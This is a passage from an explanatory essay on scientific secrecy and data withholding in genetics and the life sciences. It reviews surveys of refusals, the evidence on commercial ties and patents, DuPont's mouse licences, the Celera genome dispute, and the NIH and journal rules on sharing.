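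The 12% who admitted refusing are harder to explain. If geneticists mostly wrote to each other, those 12% would have had to refuse seven or eight requests each. A laboratory with a widely requested mouse strain might do that, and Campbell's group found that scientists who received many requests were more likely to refuse. But some refusers must have forgotten, or not thought of an unanswered letter as a refusal. Others may have been abroad or at universities outside the sample.

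Because of these refusals, 28% of geneticists had been unable to confirm published research, 24% had published their own work late, and 21% had abandoned a line of research. Some told Campbell's group that they had refused or delayed requests from laboratories that had first turned them down. Of the geneticists, 35% thought that withholding had grown over the previous ten years, though this too relies on memory.

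Among geneticists who admitted refusing requests related to their published work, 80% said that it took too much effort to produce what was requested. 64% cited protecting a student's or junior colleague's ability to publish, and 53% cited protecting their own. Patents and licences ranked far lower. These answers probably understate commercial motives, because scientists may find it easier to mention a student's career than their own shares. The answers about effort are more believable, because scientists have more reason to be embarrassed by that explanation than to invent it.

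### What counts as withholding

The same 2000 questionnaire also produced much higher figures, because it covered more than refused requests. In *Data withholding in genetics and the other life sciences* (2006), Blumenthal and colleagues counted anyone who had withheld in any of 13 ways in the previous three years, including keeping quiet about unpublished work in conversation or at a seminar, leaving information out of a manuscript to protect a scientific lead or its commercial value, and delaying publication by more than six months. By this count, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld something.

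More geneticists had withheld information when publishing (35%) than in conversation (23%). If those two kinds of withholding cover all 13 acts, about 14% of geneticists had done both. Other life scientists were less likely to have done either, at 25% when publishing and 12% in conversation. Genetics was more crowded and more commercial than most of biology, so the gap is consistent with either explanation of the new secrecy, competition or commerce.

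American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002), which drew on the same survey, reported that about 30% of geneticists had withheld results from other academics before publication. The reasons they called very important included protecting their students' ability to publish (three-quarters of them), protecting their own (67%), and honouring an agreement with an industry sponsor (only 21%).

Geneticists also held conflicting views. Nine in ten agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers, but half agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect priority. Of those who had shared unpublished work, more than half said that it led to collaborations and new publications, and 35% said that someone had used it to publish before them. The conflicting views match Mitroff's norms and counter-norms, and the reported experiences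 suggest that a scientist who keeps quiet at a conference may be acting on a past loss.

Withholding also affected scientists early in their careers. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, Vogeli and colleagues report a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows at 50 universities. Some 23% had been denied information, data, materials or programming that they requested from a published study, and about 21% had been denied the same for unpublished research. 7.9% admitted refusing someone else. The faculty figure of 47% is twice as high as the 23% for trainees, but trainees have had less time and fewer reasons to ask. At a failure rate of one in ten, two or three requests each would be enough to produce 23%.

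Of the trainees, 51% said that withholding had slowed their own research. At most 44% had been refused something themselves, even if the two groups reporting refusals did not overlap. Some of the 51% were presumably describing what happened to a supervisor or colleague, and others may have been giving a general impression. A third of the trainees thought that withholding had harmed their education.

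### Did refusals become more common?

In the autumn of 2004 Walsh, Cho and Cohen surveyed biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, non-profit institutes and government laboratories. They received 414 replies, 40% of the eligible sample. *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research* (2005) reports that non-respondents held as many patents on average as respondents but had published slightly more papers, 5.6 against 4.9 in two years. Since scientists who publish a lot refuse requests more often, the survey may slightly understate refusals.

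Respondents to the survey by Walsh and colleagues said that 18% of the requests they made had failed, but put the figure at 7% for requests they received. The gap is smaller in number of refusals, since each respondent had made about nine requests over two years and received about sixteen, which works out to 1.6 refusals reported by requesters and 1.1 by recipients. Life scientists in the 2000 survey also reported receiving more requests than they made, in their case more than twice as many. Laboratories at rich universities may receive more requests than they send because scientists abroad and at small colleges write to them. People who find requests a nuisance may also remember more of them than there were.

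Among genomics researchers alone, Walsh and colleagues also found a refusal rate of 18% (±3.7 points), based on averages of 7.61 requests and 1.36 refusals. Campbell's group had found a rate of 10% for the late 1990s. If the two figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate nearly doubled in about five years.

The two surveys may not measure the same thing, because Campbell's group asked only about published work and Walsh's group did not specify. To check, Walsh and colleagues telephoned more than 60% of the respondents who had met a refusal. Only 11% of requests concerned unpublished work, and holders refused those no more often than the rest, which removes this objection to comparing the surveys. But the first survey covered three years and the second two, they used different lists of scientists, and far fewer people replied to the second. Refusals probably became more common, though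 the size of the increase is uncertain.

The 2004 survey is better evidence on how refusals happened. Material transfer agreements, the contracts that critics often blame for the loss of friendly exchange, accompanied 42% of requests. About one request in nine led to more than a month of negotiation, and 8% stopped the research for more than a month. Yet requests failed less often when the holder asked for a contract (12%) than when the holder did not (23%). A holder who sends a contract is at least willing to consider sharing, while many refusals were probably unanswered requests. However, 30% of the contracts restricted what the recipient could publish.

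Among academics who had requested drugs or possible drugs, 54% of those who asked other academics got everything they asked for, compared with only 35% of those who asked companies. Overall, 30% of scientists in industry had failed to get the last thing they requested, compared with 19% of academics.

Walsh's group found that in 2004, 14% of academics had abandoned a project in the previous two years because another academic did not supply something. Campbell's group found a rate of 21% over three years. Both work out to 7% a year. The effect on science is less clear because, as Walsh and colleagues point out, a scientist who gives up may only have been about to duplicate somebody else's work.

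Cohen and Walsh drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. A holder can refuse a request without penalty by ignoring the letter, yet about 80% of requests succeeded. They took this as evidence that the norm of sharing was still strong, even if it was weakening.

### The 2000 survey repeated in 2013

The best check on the trend came in 2013, when Campbell and a new team mailed many of the same questions to 3,000 scientists chosen in the same way as in 2000 (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, *Codifying Collegiality*, 2014). Of those eligible, 1,165 people (41%) replied. The shares who had refused somebody at least once, or had been refused at least once, did not differ significantly from those in 2000. If refusals had become as common by 2004 as Walsh's figures suggest, these shares would probably have been higher in 2013 than in 2000.

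Life scientists received an average of 19.4 requests from colleagues in the three years before the 2000 survey and 10.8 in the three years before the 2013 survey. The average number they made fell from 8.4 to 6.6. In the 2013 survey, they also reported making an average of 8.4 requests to public repositories, which funders and journals had encouraged them to use.

Because scientists made fewer requests but the same share of scientists met a refusal, each request may have become slightly more likely to be refused. In the simple model above, the refusal rate would have to rise from 10% to about 12.5% to keep that share the same. A likely reason is that scientists now got easily shared material, such as published gene sequences, from repositories and asked colleagues for the rest. The survey was too small to confirm or rule out such a slight difference. Scientists in 2013 were also less likely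 to say that sharing had led to new research or collaborations, perhaps because downloading material does not put them in contact with each other.

The lower response rate makes the comparison less reliable. If guarded scientists were more likely to stop answering questionnaires, withholding in 2013 was more common than the survey found. The Walsh group's check on non-respondents in 2004 found only small differences from respondents, but it is not known whether this was true of other surveys.

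### Testing by asking

Nobody seems to have repeated the questionnaire since 2013. Later studies have been narrower. They include a survey by Hamilton, Page and colleagues, *Cancer researchers' experiences with and perceptions of research data sharing*, and *A Double-Edged Sword*, based on interviews with 23 American genetic researchers, who still complained about the work that sharing takes and the limits set by industry. Neither gives a rate for molecular biology that can be compared with the 2000 and 2013 figures.

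Another way to measure withholding is to request data and record what arrives, which avoids relying on anyone's memory or candour. In 2012 *Mine, Yours, Ours?* reported this kind of test on studies of human genetic variation. For 23.2% of the datasets, the published paper and its supplements did not provide the full data. After the team e-mailed all the authors repeatedly, 16.6% of the datasets were still missing. In most of these cases the paper gave only statistics calculated from the data, which readers cannot check without the originals.

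A test across many fields in 2021 had worse results. In *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, the researchers obtained the data in 39.4% of cases, were refused in 19.4%, and got neither data nor a refusal in about two-fifths. They obtained data for 29% of papers from the earlier of the two periods they studied and 56% from the later one, so some authors had probably lost the files or moved to other work.

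These results look far worse than the 80% or 90% success rates scientists reported in the surveys, but the requests were different. A biologist who wants a plasmid usually writes to somebody in the same field, perhaps an acquaintance, and knows what to ask for. The testers were strangers asking for whole datasets. Their method would still be the best way to find out how freely biologists now share cell lines, plasmids and mice, but nobody appears to have tried it with these materials.

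## Do commercial ties cause secrecy?

In 1998, Walsh's group asked scientists how safe they felt discussing their current work. To look for possible reasons, it also asked whether they feared that a rival would publish first, whether a company funded their research, whether they worked with company scientists, and whether they had applied for a patent in the past five years. Hong and Walsh used the answers to estimate how strongly each of these was associated with guardedness, holding constant the others as well as field, sex, seniority, publications and type of university. Only 143 of the 202 scientists had answered every question.

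### Fear of rivals and company money

Hong and Walsh's results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 2.2 raises those odds to 2.2, which is a chance of 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 69%. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Hong and Walsh's standard errors. The last column shows how each ratio would change a scientist's 50% chance of giving a more guarded answer.

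| | Odds ratio | Range | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step up in fear of being beaten | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.3 | 69% |
| Company funding | 6.4 | 1.2 to 36 | 86% |
| Company collaborator | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1.1 | 17% |
| Patent application | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.4 | 49% |

Company funding has the largest odds ratio, but fear of rivals explains more of the differences between scientists. On the four-point fear scale, the odds for scientists at the top were nearly 11 times the odds for those at the bottom. Fear was also common, while only about 5% of the sample, roughly ten people, had company funding.

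With ten people, one different answer changes the odds a lot. The odds are 4 if eight of the ten are guarded, 9 if nine are, and 2.3 if seven are. The true ratio for company funding could therefore be anything from almost no effect to a very large one. When Hong and Walsh filled in the missing answers statistically and used all 202 scientists, that ratio fell to 2.2 and was no longer distinguishable from no effect. The ratio for fear of rivals hardly changed.

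The same pattern was stronger among the 64 biologists with complete answers. Each one-step increase in fear multiplied their odds of being guarded by about 4.5, compared with 1.6 for physicists and mathematicians. Patenting made no detectable difference to how guarded biologists were, though physicists and mathematicians who had applied for patents may have been more guarded. The odds ratio for company funding among physicists and mathematicians was about 48, but it depends on about four physicists, because no mathematician had company funding.

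Scientists who worked with company researchers seem to have been more open, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. Hong and Walsh suggest that companies often want quick, useful information more than exclusive information, and may let their academic partners keep talking to hear what the rest of the field knows. A laboratory that only takes a company's money may be closer to a subcontractor. This explanation is plausible, but only about a dozen scientists had company collaborators, and the estimates for funding and collaboration nearly cancel out for a scientist who had both.

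The finding about rivalry also has a weakness. Respondents reported their fear and their guardedness on the same form, and a cautious person may give cautious answers to both questions. Because the calculation holds fear constant, any secrecy that commerce causes by attracting more rivals would count as an effect of rivalry.

### Which scientists attract companies

The larger surveys link commerce to other kinds of withholding. In Blumenthal's 1997 survey, scientists with a research relationship with a company were more likely to have delayed a paper by more than six months. Those who had commercialized their own results were more likely to have delayed a paper and to have refused a colleague's request. Campbell's group again linked commerce to refusals in 2000, and Campbell and Bendavid specifically mention patenting and founding a company.

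These surveys measured something broader than Hong and Walsh did, which may explain why their results on patents seem to conflict. Hong and Walsh asked only about patent applications, while Blumenthal and Campbell also counted licences, trade secrets, products on sale and start-up companies. Blumenthal and Campbell also asked about finished papers and requests, whereas Hong and Walsh asked about conversation. A patent lawyer has good reason to delay a paper but much less reason to care whether a biologist talks about planned experiments.

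Still, none of these surveys can show that the company tie came before the secrecy. Companies may have picked scientists who already had many rivals. The studies reviewed in *The patenting universities* (Baldini, 2006) found that scientists who patented more also tended to publish more and be cited more. The scientists in Blumenthal's survey who refused to share were also more productive than their colleagues.

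A survey can find more refusals among scientists with company ties even if the ties have no effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 biologists work on popular problems, and that 30% of them refuse requests, compared with 10% of everyone else. Within each group, biologists with and without ties refuse at the same rate. But companies prefer popular problems, so 60% of the 200 have a tie, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 52 of the 280 biologists with ties refuse requests (19%), compared with 88 of the 720 without ties (12%). Refusal is about 1.5 times as common among those with ties only because they are more likely to work on popular problems.

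Researchers reduce this error by adjusting for publications and seniority, as Hong and Walsh did, but a scientist's publication count is a poor measure of how many rivals are pursuing the same gene.

Hong and Walsh cite later work by Walsh's group in which scientists with industry funding delayed publication more, but the amount of funding had no effect. If money itself made scientists secretive, one would expect more money to make them more so. Selection could explain the pattern, if scientists already inclined to delay publication were more likely to take industry funding. Contracts could also explain it, since a clause that lets the company read papers first works the same way in a small grant as in a large one.

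Studies of trainees are no clearer. According to Baldini, Michael Gluck and colleagues surveyed almost 700 life-science students and postdoctoral fellows in 1985 and found that those with direct company support had published fewer papers. Teresa Behrens and Denis Gray later surveyed 482 graduate students and found that, at least in chemical and electrical engineering, having a sponsor mattered more than whether the sponsor was a company or the government.

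### Do patents put other scientists off?

In 1998 the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg argued in *Science* that biomedical research was in danger of becoming an "anticommons", a resource that people use too little because too many owners can each block access to it. This is the opposite of a commons, such as a shared pasture, which people overuse because nobody can keep anybody out. A biologist who needs ten tools, each patented by a different owner, must reach an agreement with all ten. If each negotiation has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

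Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, tested the claim on discoveries that appeared in both a paper and a patent. They took the 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and found a matching US patent for 169 of them. The patents were granted about three years after the papers came out, on average. Until then the owner could not sue anyone, and many readers would not have known that a patent was coming, because nearly all applications were still confidential. Each discovery therefore spent some years as ordinary open science before it came under a patent.

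Citations to a paper rise and fall with age, so Murray and Stern compared the patented papers with unpatented ones from the same journal. After the patent grant, citations fell by 9% to 17% relative to the number expected. The papers averaged about nine citations a year, so they lost about one or two a year. The decline grew over time and was clearest for papers whose authors all worked in universities or other public institutions. Readers probably expected a company to patent its results and were more surprised when a university did.

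Some details fit the anticommons argument. Citations fell more when the patent cited many earlier patents, which suggests a field crowded with owners. But patents on research tools, which ought to do the most harm, reduced citations no more than other patents did. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, because a scientist worried about a patent might keep using the method but stop citing the paper.

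In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found a different result for human genes. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with later research and commercial investment on the same genes. Patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with other genes would have been misleading for the same reason as in the example of the 1,000 biologists.

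Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Applicants do not choose their examiner, so getting a lenient one is largely a matter of chance. With both methods, they found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later work.

This is stronger evidence than the citation counts, although an average can hide a few patents that did real damage. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) notes that earlier studies, which suggested that patents and similar rights might deter 30% or more of later innovation, had measured intermediate steps such as citations. Sampat and Williams measured the later innovations themselves. (Not every kind of ownership was harmless, since Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*,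 had found less follow-up work on genes whose sequences the company Celera controlled for a time.)

### DuPont's mice

In the early 1980s Philip Leder of Harvard and his colleague Tim Stewart put a cancer gene into a mouse embryo and produced a mouse that was highly susceptible to tumours. They described this "Oncomouse" in the journal *Cell* in 1984, and four years later it became the first mammal patented in the US. The chemical company DuPont gave money to Leder's laboratory, took part in the decision to patent the mouse, and held the exclusive licence. DuPont also controlled Cre-lox, its own method for switching off a gene in one tissue but not in the rest of the animal.

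DuPont's terms required universities to report on their progress every year, limit informal exchanges of mice between colleagues, and agree to "reach-through" rights, which gave DuPont a share of the income from any product that scientists developed with the mice. The company also asked to review papers before publication. DuPont's contract with one laboratory thus restricted scientists all over the country who had no company ties themselves.

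Leading mouse geneticists met in 1992 to organise against DuPont's terms. One of them, Harold Varmus, became director of the NIH and negotiated two agreements with the company, for Cre-lox in July 1998 and for the Oncomouse a year later. Academic scientists got a free licence that gave DuPont no reach-through rights, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit centre in Maine that breeds research mice, could distribute the animals.

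These agreements come close to an experiment, because DuPont gave up restrictions on some mice while the rules for others stayed the same. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to the papers that first described 2,171 mice. DuPont's agreements covered 130 of these. Almost all the others were "knock-out" mice, in which scientists had disabled a gene. That method was patented too, but the University of Utah never enforced its patent.

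After the restrictions ended, annual citations to papers on DuPont's mice rose by about 30% relative to papers on the other mice. The increase was 22% in the first three years, after a short allowance for publication lags, and 43% later. Most of it came from senior authors who had not cited the mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also report that scientists took the research in more varied directions and did not create fewer new mice.

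This is the best evidence that a commercial restriction held research back, because scientists did not choose the date of the agreements and had little reason to expect them. The comparison with Utah's mice suggests that owning a patent matters less than enforcing it.

But the agreements changed several things at once, so it is harder to say what helped. The Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing Oncomice in defiance of DuPont, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed a legal risk. Citations to papers on Oncomice rose by 27%. No similar centre had supplied Cre-lox mice before 1998, so that agreement created a supplier as well as removing the legal risk, and citations rose by 47%. Only 28 of the mice were Cre-lox, so the difference may not mean much, but it is what one would expect if difficulty obtaining the mice was part of the problem.

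### Refused materials and ignored patents

Most academics seem to have paid little attention to patents. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) added to the 414 scientists who had answered the 2004 survey another 93 who worked on three proteins that carry signals in and between cells. The group chose these proteins because many owners held patents on them and companies hoped for large profits, so patents were most likely to block academic research there. Even these scientists could mostly use the knowledge they needed.

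Patents had little influence on what scientists chose to study, either. When the 414 explained their choice of a recent major project, 97% said that scientific importance had mattered more than moderately. About 7% said the same about the chance to patent the results, and about 7% said it about the number of patents on the tools they would need. Among the 37 working on drugs and other therapies, both patent figures were about 20%.

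Many academics believed that research was exempt from patent law, but in *Madey v. Duke* (2002) an American court made clear that no general exemption protected them. Baldini reports that Walsh's group had earlier conducted 70 interviews and heard of almost no promising project that had stopped because of patents on research tools. Only ten of the interviewees were academic researchers, which is one reason the later survey was needed.

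Getting materials was a bigger obstacle. Refusals were more likely when scientists were competing with each other, when the material was expensive to provide, when the holder had a history of commercial activity, and when the material was a drug. Whether anyone had patented the material did not seem to matter.

Cohen and Walsh explain this by distinguishing the legal power to exclude people from the practical power to do so. To enforce a patent against an academic, the owner has to find out about the experiment, hire lawyers and sue a university over work that may never earn any money, while the holder of a cell line only has to ignore a request for it. The person asking also has fewer ways around a refusal. Scientists who read a gene's sequence can usually make the DNA themselves, but engineering a new mouse in the 1990s took at least 18 months.

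Universities also deal with far more contracts over materials than patents. In Campbell and Bendavid's 2001 survey of university licensing offices, the average office handled about 194 material transfer agreements in a year and obtained about 22 patents. Herder (2012), in *Choice Patents*, points out that citation studies suggest patents undermine the use of knowledge, while surveys find that patents do not hinder scientists but contracts over materials slow them down. Both could be right, because a university that has just received a patent may start attaching terms to the mouse or cell line that goes with it, and citations would then fall even if nobody had read the patent.

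### Where commerce and rivalry combine

The Cre-lox mice show how commercial restrictions and rivalry for credit can strengthen each other. Before 1998, scientists could sometimes get these mice informally from the scientists who had made them, but Murray and colleagues report that the makers often wanted to be co-authors of the resulting papers. DuPont's terms probably made it easier to insist on co-authorship, because a scientist who refused had to sign with the company or spend a year and a half making another mouse. Both the restrictions and the rivalry kept the mice scarce, and a public supplier weakened both.

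Silence about unfinished work, by contrast, seems to come mostly from rivalry. A later survey of more than 7,000 researchers in nine disciplines, by Jerry and Marie Thursby and colleagues, is consistent with this. More than two-thirds had made results public before formal publication at least once, and those who shared least worried most about being scooped (reported in Sing Chawla 2018, *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*).

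About three-quarters of biologists in that survey had disclosed results before publication, much the same as mathematicians, who have far less to sell. About 55% of engineers and 40% of computer scientists had done so. If commerce were the main cause of secrecy, biologists should have disclosed much less often than mathematicians. Commerce still seems to matter, since the Thursbys and colleagues attributed 70% of the variation between fields to researchers' beliefs about norms, competition and commercialization taken together.

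Companies can delay publication more directly, by writing the delay into contracts. Campbell and Bendavid cite a survey in which more than 80% of life-science companies that paid for university research said their agreements sometimes required academics to keep results secret until a patent application was filed. The contract causes this delay, even if the scientists who sign one already differed from their colleagues. A university can limit the harm by refusing any delay longer than the filing takes.

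The main reasons scientists give for refusing to send materials are the effort involved and fear of rivals. Company founders and patent holders also refuse more often than other scientists, but no experiment has shown how much of that is due to the company. These studies do not single out consultants, or shareholders who did not help found the company, so Kenney's concern about professors who own stock remains largely untested. Details that scientists leave out of papers to protect trade secrets are even harder to study.

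Direct company funding cannot explain much of the change among biologists. The share who were guarded about their current work rose by 32 percentage points between 1966 and 1998, yet only 7% of biologists had company funding in 1998. Even if that funding had made all of them guarded, it would account for only 7 of the 32 points. The rest must come from rivalry, other ties, differences between the two surveys, or the general commercial outlook that Wright described.

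## The genome race and the rules that brought sharing back

DuPont loosened its terms under pressure from the NIH, and research on its mice increased afterwards. The race to read the human genome raised the same problem on a much larger scale. A genome is all of an organism's DNA, and the human genome has about three billion chemical letters, called bases. Whoever read the sequence could give it away, sell it, or try to do both.

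Governments and charities launched the Human Genome Project in 1990, expecting it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. The NIH itself made one of the early ownership claims when it applied for patents on 2,700 gene fragments in 1991 and 1992. Craig Venter, a biologist then at the agency, had found a quick way to tag genes by reading short pieces of them. Drug companies and some academics protested the applications. According to *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study*, written by the *Science* editor who later handled Venter's genome paper, fear of such patents was one reason the main sequencing laboratories agreed in 1996 to give their data away.

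### Sequence within a day

They reached the agreement in Bermuda that February. According to the *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting*, issued by the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), laboratories were to release sequence "as soon as possible", and some would do so automatically every day. Guyer, in *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, gives the famous 24-hour figure as a suggestion for unfinished stretches of one to two thousand bases. Until then, American policy had allowed six months before release.

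Quick release made the sequence harder to patent and stopped the big centres from exploiting their data before others saw it. But the habit of sharing data well before publication was older than the patent dispute. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces it to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans* and shared unfinished maps of its genes to catch errors and track progress. By 1995 better computing had made daily release possible, and two of the worm biologists, John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, proposed it for all the project's human DNA.

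Goodwill among worm biologists would not have been enough to hold the whole project to the sharing rules. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90% of its human sequencing, so other countries had to go along with them. The German research ministry had wanted to give companies three months' advance access to the data it paid for, but it backed down when American and British scientists threatened to shut German laboratories out. As Williams notes, laboratories that broke the rules could also expect this to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

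The agreement did not settle who could publish first. A team that posted its raw sequence every night might need years to finish and analyse a genome, and a stranger could publish the interesting parts in the meantime. The sequencers therefore let anyone use the data but expected others to hold back certain papers until the team had published its own. A meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003 endorsed this custom without setting a time limit. Breaking it could have consequences. In 2009 researchers retracted a paper on a gene linked to addiction because one of them had promised not to submit anything from the dataset before a date that was still two weeks off.

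### Celera and its journal

In May 1998 Venter and Michael Hunkapiller, who represented a maker of sequencing machines, announced a company, Celera, that would read the human genome for $200 million to $250 million and finish four years before the public project. It would release data every quarter. When Waterston objected that this was very different from overnight release, Venter replied that it was closer to nightly than to never. The Wellcome Trust doubled its contribution to the public project, and the public laboratories moved their finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised an earlier rough draft.

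Celera planned to make its money from subscriptions. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for its database, and universities and other non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. US copyright law would not have protected the sequence if Celera had published it. In 1991 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about a telephone directory, that copyright does not cover facts, however much work went into collecting them. European law protected databases for 15 years, but in the United States a competitor could have copied the sequence from GenBank, the public DNA database, and sold it with its own software. So Celera used contracts that barred anyone who looked at the data from passing it on.

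Venter also wanted scientific credit, so he needed to publish in a journal. *Science*, like other leading journals, expected authors to deposit DNA sequences in GenBank. Its new editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, had complained as Stanford's president in 1980 that biologists no longer shared as they used to. Kennedy thought publication with restrictions was better than none.

Celera's first offer, in June 2000, would have let academics search the sequence only on the company's website and charged companies to see any of it. *Science* rejected this and bargained for months. Under the final terms, as Smaglik (2000) reported, publicly funded scientists could download up to a million bases, about one three-thousandth of the genome, without signing a contract. Company scientists had to promise in writing not to commercialize their results or redistribute the data. *Science* also insisted on keeping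 its own copy of the data.

Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute told Smaglik that this was bad for bioinformatics, the computer analysis of large sets of sequence data, but tolerable for biologists who studied single genes. Company scientists had reason to avoid Celera's data entirely, since they might later be unable to prove that they had made an invention without it. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, welcomed the deal but soon afterwards said that its terms for companies looked unworkable. The public team submitted its paper to *Nature*, and both drafts of the genome appeared in February 2001.

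The following year Kennedy told Russo, in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, that the arrangement was "an aberration", but he would not rule out another. In April 2002 *Science* published the rice genome on similar terms. Syngenta, a Swiss agricultural company, had spent about $30 million on it, according to The Independent. Academics who signed a letter could get the whole sequence on a compact disc, and could publish and patent what they found. Kennedy thought they could also sell the results, but Syngenta's spokesman said the lawyers would have to check.

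Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002) printed a protest that twenty scientists, including Birney and Sulston, had sent to *Science*'s advisers while Syngenta's paper was still a rumour. They argued that genome research needs all public sequence in one place, and asked the advisers to urge the journal to change its policy. Michael Ashburner of Cambridge, one of the twenty, said Syngenta should take out a paid advertisement if it would not follow its field's rules. Ron Cantrell, who ran the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, was among the company's defenders. He thought private money would produce much of the new knowledge and that poor farmers would gain from getting any of it.

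Kennedy argued that without restrictions on access, the data would have remained a trade secret. That may have been true of Syngenta, but a Chinese-led academic team published the sequence of a different rice strain in the same issue and agreed to put it in GenBank, according to Brickley's *A scrap over sequences take two*. Later that year, Syngenta agreed to give its data to the public rice project, which would deposit the combined sequence (Normile 2002).

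### What two years of restriction cost

The public laboratories kept working after 2001, and by 2003 they had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera's restrictions on a gene ended once its public sequence appeared. Williams used this change to measure the restrictions' effects. Of 27,882 human genes, 1,682 had for a time been available only from Celera.

By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Taken at face value, these gaps amount to about 1,400 missing papers and 40 missing tests.

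However, the public project had prioritized genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The adjusted gaps imply a total loss of about 550 papers and 24 tests. Williams puts the overall reduction in research and products at 20% to 30%.

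A comparison among Celera's genes is more convincing. The public laboratories sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and nothing in the earlier literature predicted which would come first. Research on each group increased in the year its restrictions ended. Within a few years scientists were publishing about as much on one group as on the other, but the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits in 2008. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of progress to the extra year under contract and never making it up.

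This differs from Williams's later work with Bhaven Sampat, which found that patents on genes had almost no average effect on research. One likely reason is that anyone could download a patented gene's sequence from a public database, and academics mostly ignored the patents, whereas scientists had to accept Celera's contract before they saw its data. Academic research was officially free of restrictions, yet one scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

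A firm that wanted to sell a test based on a Celera gene needed a licence. If it asked for one before starting work, it had to reveal its idea to a company that could develop the test itself. If it did the work first, it had little to bargain with because it had already spent its money. A firm could easily decide it was better to wait two years for the public sequence.

The total loss to science may have been smaller than these figures, because some researchers probably studied other genes instead. Celera's entry may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, and Williams does not try to weigh that gain against the harm. She suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to make its genes public might have preserved that gain while avoiding the harm.

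### Who could enforce the new rules

The protests over Celera led the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to set up a committee in October 2001 under the biochemist Thomas Cech. Its report, the National Research Council's *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003), described publication as an exchange in which authors get credit and must in return provide their data and materials in a form that others can build on. The committee rejected every proposed exception, including those for companies, expensive datasets and young scientists afraid of being scooped. It also ruled out demanding co-authorship in return for materials, as makers of the Cre-lox mice had often done.

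The committee had no power to punish anyone. It advised scientists to give an author 60 days to answer a request, then complain to the journal, and after another 30 days go to the author's university or funder. Editors told the committee that a telephone call usually worked. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* would go further and refuse future papers from the author, and then from the co-authors, and *Genome Research* said it would take the paper off its website. But 25 of the 56 journals in one survey had no stated policy on sharing, and few of the rest said what would happen to an author who refused.

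Journals had much more power before publication. *Nature* would not accept a paper on a new sequence without the number a public database issues when the sequence is deposited, so an author who withheld the sequence could not publish there. An editor could check for the number in a minute, without judging anyone's motives. *Science* had a similar rule but let its editor-in-chief approve other arrangements, as Kennedy had done. It later changed its instructions to require that all data needed to assess and extend a paper be available to any reader.

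A journal that acts alone risks losing authors to other journals, as happened with the public genome team. Crystallographers, who work out the shapes of proteins, solved this problem by acting together. They had a public archive from 1971, but at first it received only a handful of structures a year. In 1989 their international union called on authors to deposit their data, with an optional one-year hold on its release. Journals and the main American funders adopted the policy within a few years, and by 1999 the NIH wanted its grant holders to release structures on publication. Opponents had warned that companies would delay publishing and that journals could not enforce the rule, but several journals did enforce it.

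The chief rule on sharing materials was guidance that the NIH (1999) issued that December to everyone who held its grants and contracts. It covered research tools of all kinds, and Russo's *Regulating Researchers' 'Picks and Shovels'* mentions cell lines, animals, laboratory equipment and software. The NIH accepted that some restrictions protect legitimate commercial interests, but it wanted universities to stop attaching terms that held up other people's research. Only the NIH could enforce the guidance, through its grants, and it had difficulty noticing a refusal to share unless somebody complained.

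From October 2003 the NIH also required applicants who wanted $500,000 or more a year to say how they would share their data. Ten years later, 30% of the grant reviewers whom Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed said that these plans had not affected their judgement at all. Only 4% of scientists had ever told a funder, journal or professional association that a colleague had refused to share, and 17% had stopped working with someone because of a refusal.

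Despite this, 65% of the scientists said that NIH policies had encouraged sharing, and 35% said the same of journals. Most of those told by a journal to deposit data said they always did. Some would no doubt have shared anyway, and some may have deposited files too disorganized to use. Repositories probably helped as much as any threat, because authors could deposit their data once instead of answering each request. About a quarter of the scientists sometimes or always broke university rules by sending materials without the required contract, mostly because arranging one took too long.

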